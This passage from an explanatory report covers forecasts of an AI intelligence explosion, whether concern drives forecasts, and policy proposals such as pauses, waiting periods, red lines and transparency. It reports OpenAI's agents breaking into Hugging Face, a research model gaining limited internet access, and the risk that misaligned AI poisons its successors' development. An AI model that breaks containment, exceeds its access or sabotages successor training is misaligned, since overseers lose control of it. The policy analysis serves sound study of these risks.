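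The table doesn't show when a person's forecast is spread over many years. Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 would put him in the bottom row, but most of his concern about the near future could come from the 10–20% chance he gives an explosion within three years. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu is also hard to place, because his main worry about fast progress is who might control the best AI.

### Whether concern comes before the forecast

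Even when people who expect AGI soon also rate its risks as high, the expectation may not have caused the concern. People who already fear AI are more likely to study takeoff and learn the arguments that it will come soon. Some then take jobs in AI safety, where many of their colleagues also fear AI and expect takeoff soon. The safety leaders whose median date for AGI was 2033 had already chosen careers in preventing AI catastrophes, so their survey can't show which belief came first.

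Selection also affects the interviews, because Field and colleagues recruited partly among people who already studied self-improvement or AI safety. A random sample of AI researchers might have placed automated research much lower among the risks than 20 of these 25 interviewees did.

People can pick up both the expectation of fast progress and the concern about losing control from their social circles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also estimated higher risks from AI, but the results don't show how much of that difference came from their expertise and how much from the people they knew.

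A person's general outlook can also affect both when they expect a takeoff and how much they worry about losing control. In the Institute's later study, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes both an early takeoff and sudden extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the 2022 tournament, people who estimated higher risks from AI also estimated higher risks from nuclear war and biological threats, which their AI timelines are unlikely to explain.

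Concern may also bias the forecasts. A safety researcher has good reason to prepare for the earliest plausible date, and after years of doing so may start to treat it as the most likely one. Conversely, someone may find late dates easier to accept if believing that AI was about to become dangerous would mean giving up a rewarding job.

To find out whether expecting fast progress makes people more concerned about losing control, researchers could survey the same people before and after they learn something new about the pace of AI. Each person would need to estimate the chance of a takeoff by a fixed date, the risk of losing control if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't.

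METR's November 2026 report offered an unusually good opportunity to see how expecting faster progress changes concern about losing control, because it measured how fast Anthropic was progressing rather than whether its models would obey people. Someone who had given a 20% chance of a takeoff before 2029, with a 30% risk of losing control if it came and 2% otherwise, would have had a total risk of 7.6%. If the report raised their chance of a takeoff to 50% and changed nothing else, their total should have risen to 16%. If their total rose to 25% instead, and they still gave a 2% risk without a takeoff, they must also have raised their estimate of the risk in a takeoff from 30% to about 48%.

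The researchers would also need to follow people who hadn't changed their dates, since other events that autumn could have made everyone more worried. A better design would be to show METR's findings to a random half of the participants and compare their answers with those of the other half.

Field's 2025 survey included a small experiment on whether reading a text changed participants' opinions. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid near-future scenario. Another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions changed little whichever text people read. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many experts may also trust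 an outside measurement of a company's progress more than one person's scenario.

### Reactions in November 2026

Some people clearly treated METR's findings about speed as news about danger. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that no other news in about two years had mattered as much for judging the risk from AI. Cotra ranked METR's report well above the attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Cotra thus gave more weight to evidence about how soon far more capable AI might arrive than to evidence about how AI behaves when people fail to contain it.

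Häggström concluded that people are "in very deep trouble" unless they stop AI development almost immediately. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who had also taken METR's findings into account, called for a pause until alignment and security had greatly improved.

Estimates from before and after are hard to compare. Christiano's, for example, cover different outcomes and periods. His older estimate was a 46% chance that people would irreversibly damage their future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. His new one covers only an AI takeover within a single year, and he put the chance closer to 10% than to 1%, or well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. His concern about the near future could therefore have risen sharply even though the number fell.

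Concern also seems common beyond the people who publish forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But a single survey can't show whether their concern had recently risen, or whether earlier forecast dates were the cause.

Cotra, Häggström and Christiano had all worried about AI for years before METR's report, and people who weren't alarmed by the report had less reason to write about it. Sentinel's forecasters would be a better test, because they follow many kinds of global risk and, that autumn, also began to expect superhuman AI sooner. If they also raised their estimates of the risk by 2030, but not of the risk that superhuman AI would pose once it existed, that would be good evidence that they had become more worried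 only because they expected it sooner.

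## What people who hold each view want done

Someone who expects a takeoff in 2027 may want AI companies to stop work at once, or may want American companies to hurry to reach it before China does. The choice depends on their views about how long it would take to make AI safe, whether a lead can last, and whether rivals would slow down too.

### Pause, slow down or race

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be disastrous. Their demand doesn't depend on a takeoff in 2027. The AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 in July, when its forecast dates were later, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

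Christiano made a narrower proposal in the interview with Patel. He argued that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks AI is speeding up dangerously, but he rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits on the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian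 states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits.

Others think the prospect of self-improving AI means the United States can't slow down at all. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but one that falls behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that this story benefits the technology companies that promote it. These commercial interests are a reason for suspicion, but the argument could still be right.

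Brose's argument holds only if automating research leads to an explosion. Suppose two countries have equal chips and talent, but one starts six months earlier and has doubled its software efficiency by the time the other begins. In the growth model described earlier, if the feedback makes progress speed up (*k* = 1.2), the leader's software will be about eight times as efficient as the follower's by the leader's tenth doubling. If the feedback fades (*k* = 0.7), the leader's advantage will have shrunk to about 11% by then. Ivo therefore has much less reason than Mara to fear losing six months. Copying and theft would narrow the gap in both cases.

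Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks only an international agreement is likely to provide enough time.

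They also disagree about what a pause would do to America's lead over China. Kokotajlo thinks China's progress depends largely on America's, so slowing American progress would slow China's too, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the priority is for democracies to keep their large advantage in computing power and avoid helping China catch up. If Kokotajlo is right, a pause would shrink the lead less than opponents of a pause fear.

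A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) notes that a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI in July, and argues that racing makes no sense until the labs can keep out government hackers. People who want America to win therefore have their own reason to accept a delay for security.

People who support a pause also plan for a race. If China refused any deal, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a similar fallback, in which safety-minded companies stop just short of superintelligence and "burn the lead" on alignment research. He objects to a company stopping alone regardless of what its rivals do, because that would rule out this fallback. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*,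 replies that a company could stop and then resume if nobody else stopped.

Some opponents of a pause worry more that AI development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment would collapse and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers a very long stop unlikely because people would be unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

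### How much time a speed limit would buy

Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit is a "waiting period". For 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable model, the company would not be allowed to use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much delay each waiting period would cause if companies applied it throughout a takeoff.

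| Waiting period | Delay to a SAR | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, from a model that had badly underestimated AI's recent effect on research. If they are roughly right, even the longer waiting period would gain less than half of the extra year that Amodei thinks would help so much. He would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

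### The warning from Chan and colleagues

In September 2026, Chan and 21 other researchers set out what governments should do about a possible intelligence explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one company could run the equivalent of millions of them. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would fill a researcher's working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

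An explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, but Chan and colleagues also describe three dangers. Threats could develop faster than defences. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. People could lose control if misaligned AI "poisoned" the development of its successors. And a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. This last danger is a problem for the race argument, because a more decisive lead would give rivals more reason to prevent it.

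Their first recommendation is that governments find out what is happening inside the companies. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But companies mostly choose which figures to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring standard reports, and possibly basing outside inspectors at the companies, as at American nuclear plants.

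They also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research, such as limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period, or the power to pause particular work in a data centre. Finally, they want governments to prepare for an explosion with emergency plans, defences against misuse and stronger checks on power.

Chan and colleagues don't call for a pause now, which may be why people from competing companies could agree on the text. They leave open whether shortages of chips or data, tasks that are hard to automate, or long training runs would prevent an explosion. They add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains still took time. They also haven't settled how to define the start of an explosion, which matters because they want governments to act as evidence emerges. They warn that a badly designed power to slow research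 could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

### Red lines and transparency

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses it. One example, from a statement known as the Beijing Consensus, is that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems.

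The main difficulty with red lines is choosing the limit. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but AI could exceed the chosen score without being dangerous, or become dangerous below it. Timing is also hard, because a limit set too early blocks useful work and one set too late is useless. One laboratory researcher thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A former laboratory researcher still saw a case for red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

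Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured transparency, though only five clearly said they preferred it to fixed limits. The most common suggestions were compulsory reports on the automation of AI research and more information about models that companies use only internally. Uncertainty largely explains the appeal of transparency. People who disagree about whether a takeoff is coming can all want to know how much research AI is doing, and they can support a reporting rule without agreeing in advance on what would be dangerous. But reports alone don't stop anything, so someone still has to decide when to act.

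### The cost of acting on dates that prove too early

Sceptics worry that rules written for a takeoff would do harm if no takeoff happened. One laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that AI that passed a forbidden threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban would only have blocked progress.

Strict rules would especially threaten open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall an open model or make its users observe a waiting period, so such rules could amount to a ban. Universities and small companies that rely on open models would suffer immediately, whether or not a takeoff followed. Lambert made this kind of complaint about the warnings of 2023 and 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting AI to a few companies would also make society more fragile, and that strengthening defences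 is better. Someone who expects a takeoff can reply that a developer also can't recall an open model that proves dangerous.

Sceptics would lose more from some rules than from others. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that opponents of the employees' statement want AI to advance quickly, but that the progress they imagine is much slower than what the signatories want to prevent. If Lambert is right that progress won't run away, a limit that blocked only a tenfold acceleration would sacrifice almost no progress, while a pause would still sacrifice a lot.

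### What companies and governments have done

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A company might respond to a containment failure this way even if it expected AI to improve slowly. Pachocki's own words are better evidence that speed worries him. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI loses little by pausing for eleven days, so the pause doesn't show how much of its lead the company would give up.

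On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than two weeks earlier, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

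After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's brief record of the meeting, though Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". An official who thinks a takeoff is impossible could still want a person to decide whether to fire a missile. The leaders announced no joint limit on automated AI research, which would be much stronger evidence that the two governments expect a takeoff.

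### Measures that suit several timelines

Some measures would be useful whether a takeoff comes in 2027, in 2045 or never.

| Measure | Use if a takeoff comes soon | Use if progress stays gradual | Supporters include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and outside checks on automated AI research | Warn governments in time to act | Show that early dates were wrong | Chan and colleagues, Amodei, Lifland, most interviewees |
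| Stronger security at AI companies | Keeps rivals from stealing the most dangerous models | Protects trade secrets and customers | Christiano, Harjas |
| Ways to verify an international agreement | Make a joint slowdown possible | Could support narrower agreements | Chan and colleagues, Field |
| Defences against biological threats | Reduce harm from misused AI | Help against natural outbreaks too | Chan and colleagues |

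RAND has built a strategy on this reasoning. It thinks the path to superintelligence is so uncertain that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, as Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes transparency laws and limits on chip exports in similar terms, although export limits appeal mostly to people who want to preserve an American lead.

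Field recommends that Congress question company leaders and senior researchers under oath, and that a government body hold regular, anonymous interviews with laboratory staff, so that officials hear what researchers expect as well as what their employers announce. He also points to a list of 23 "low-regret" policies from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

People who support these measures still disagree about a pause. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, but still wants companies to stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools for a slowdown, without a commitment to use them. Work on those tools has to start before everyone agrees on a date, because the technology for checking whether another country is keeping its promises doesn't yet exist at scale.
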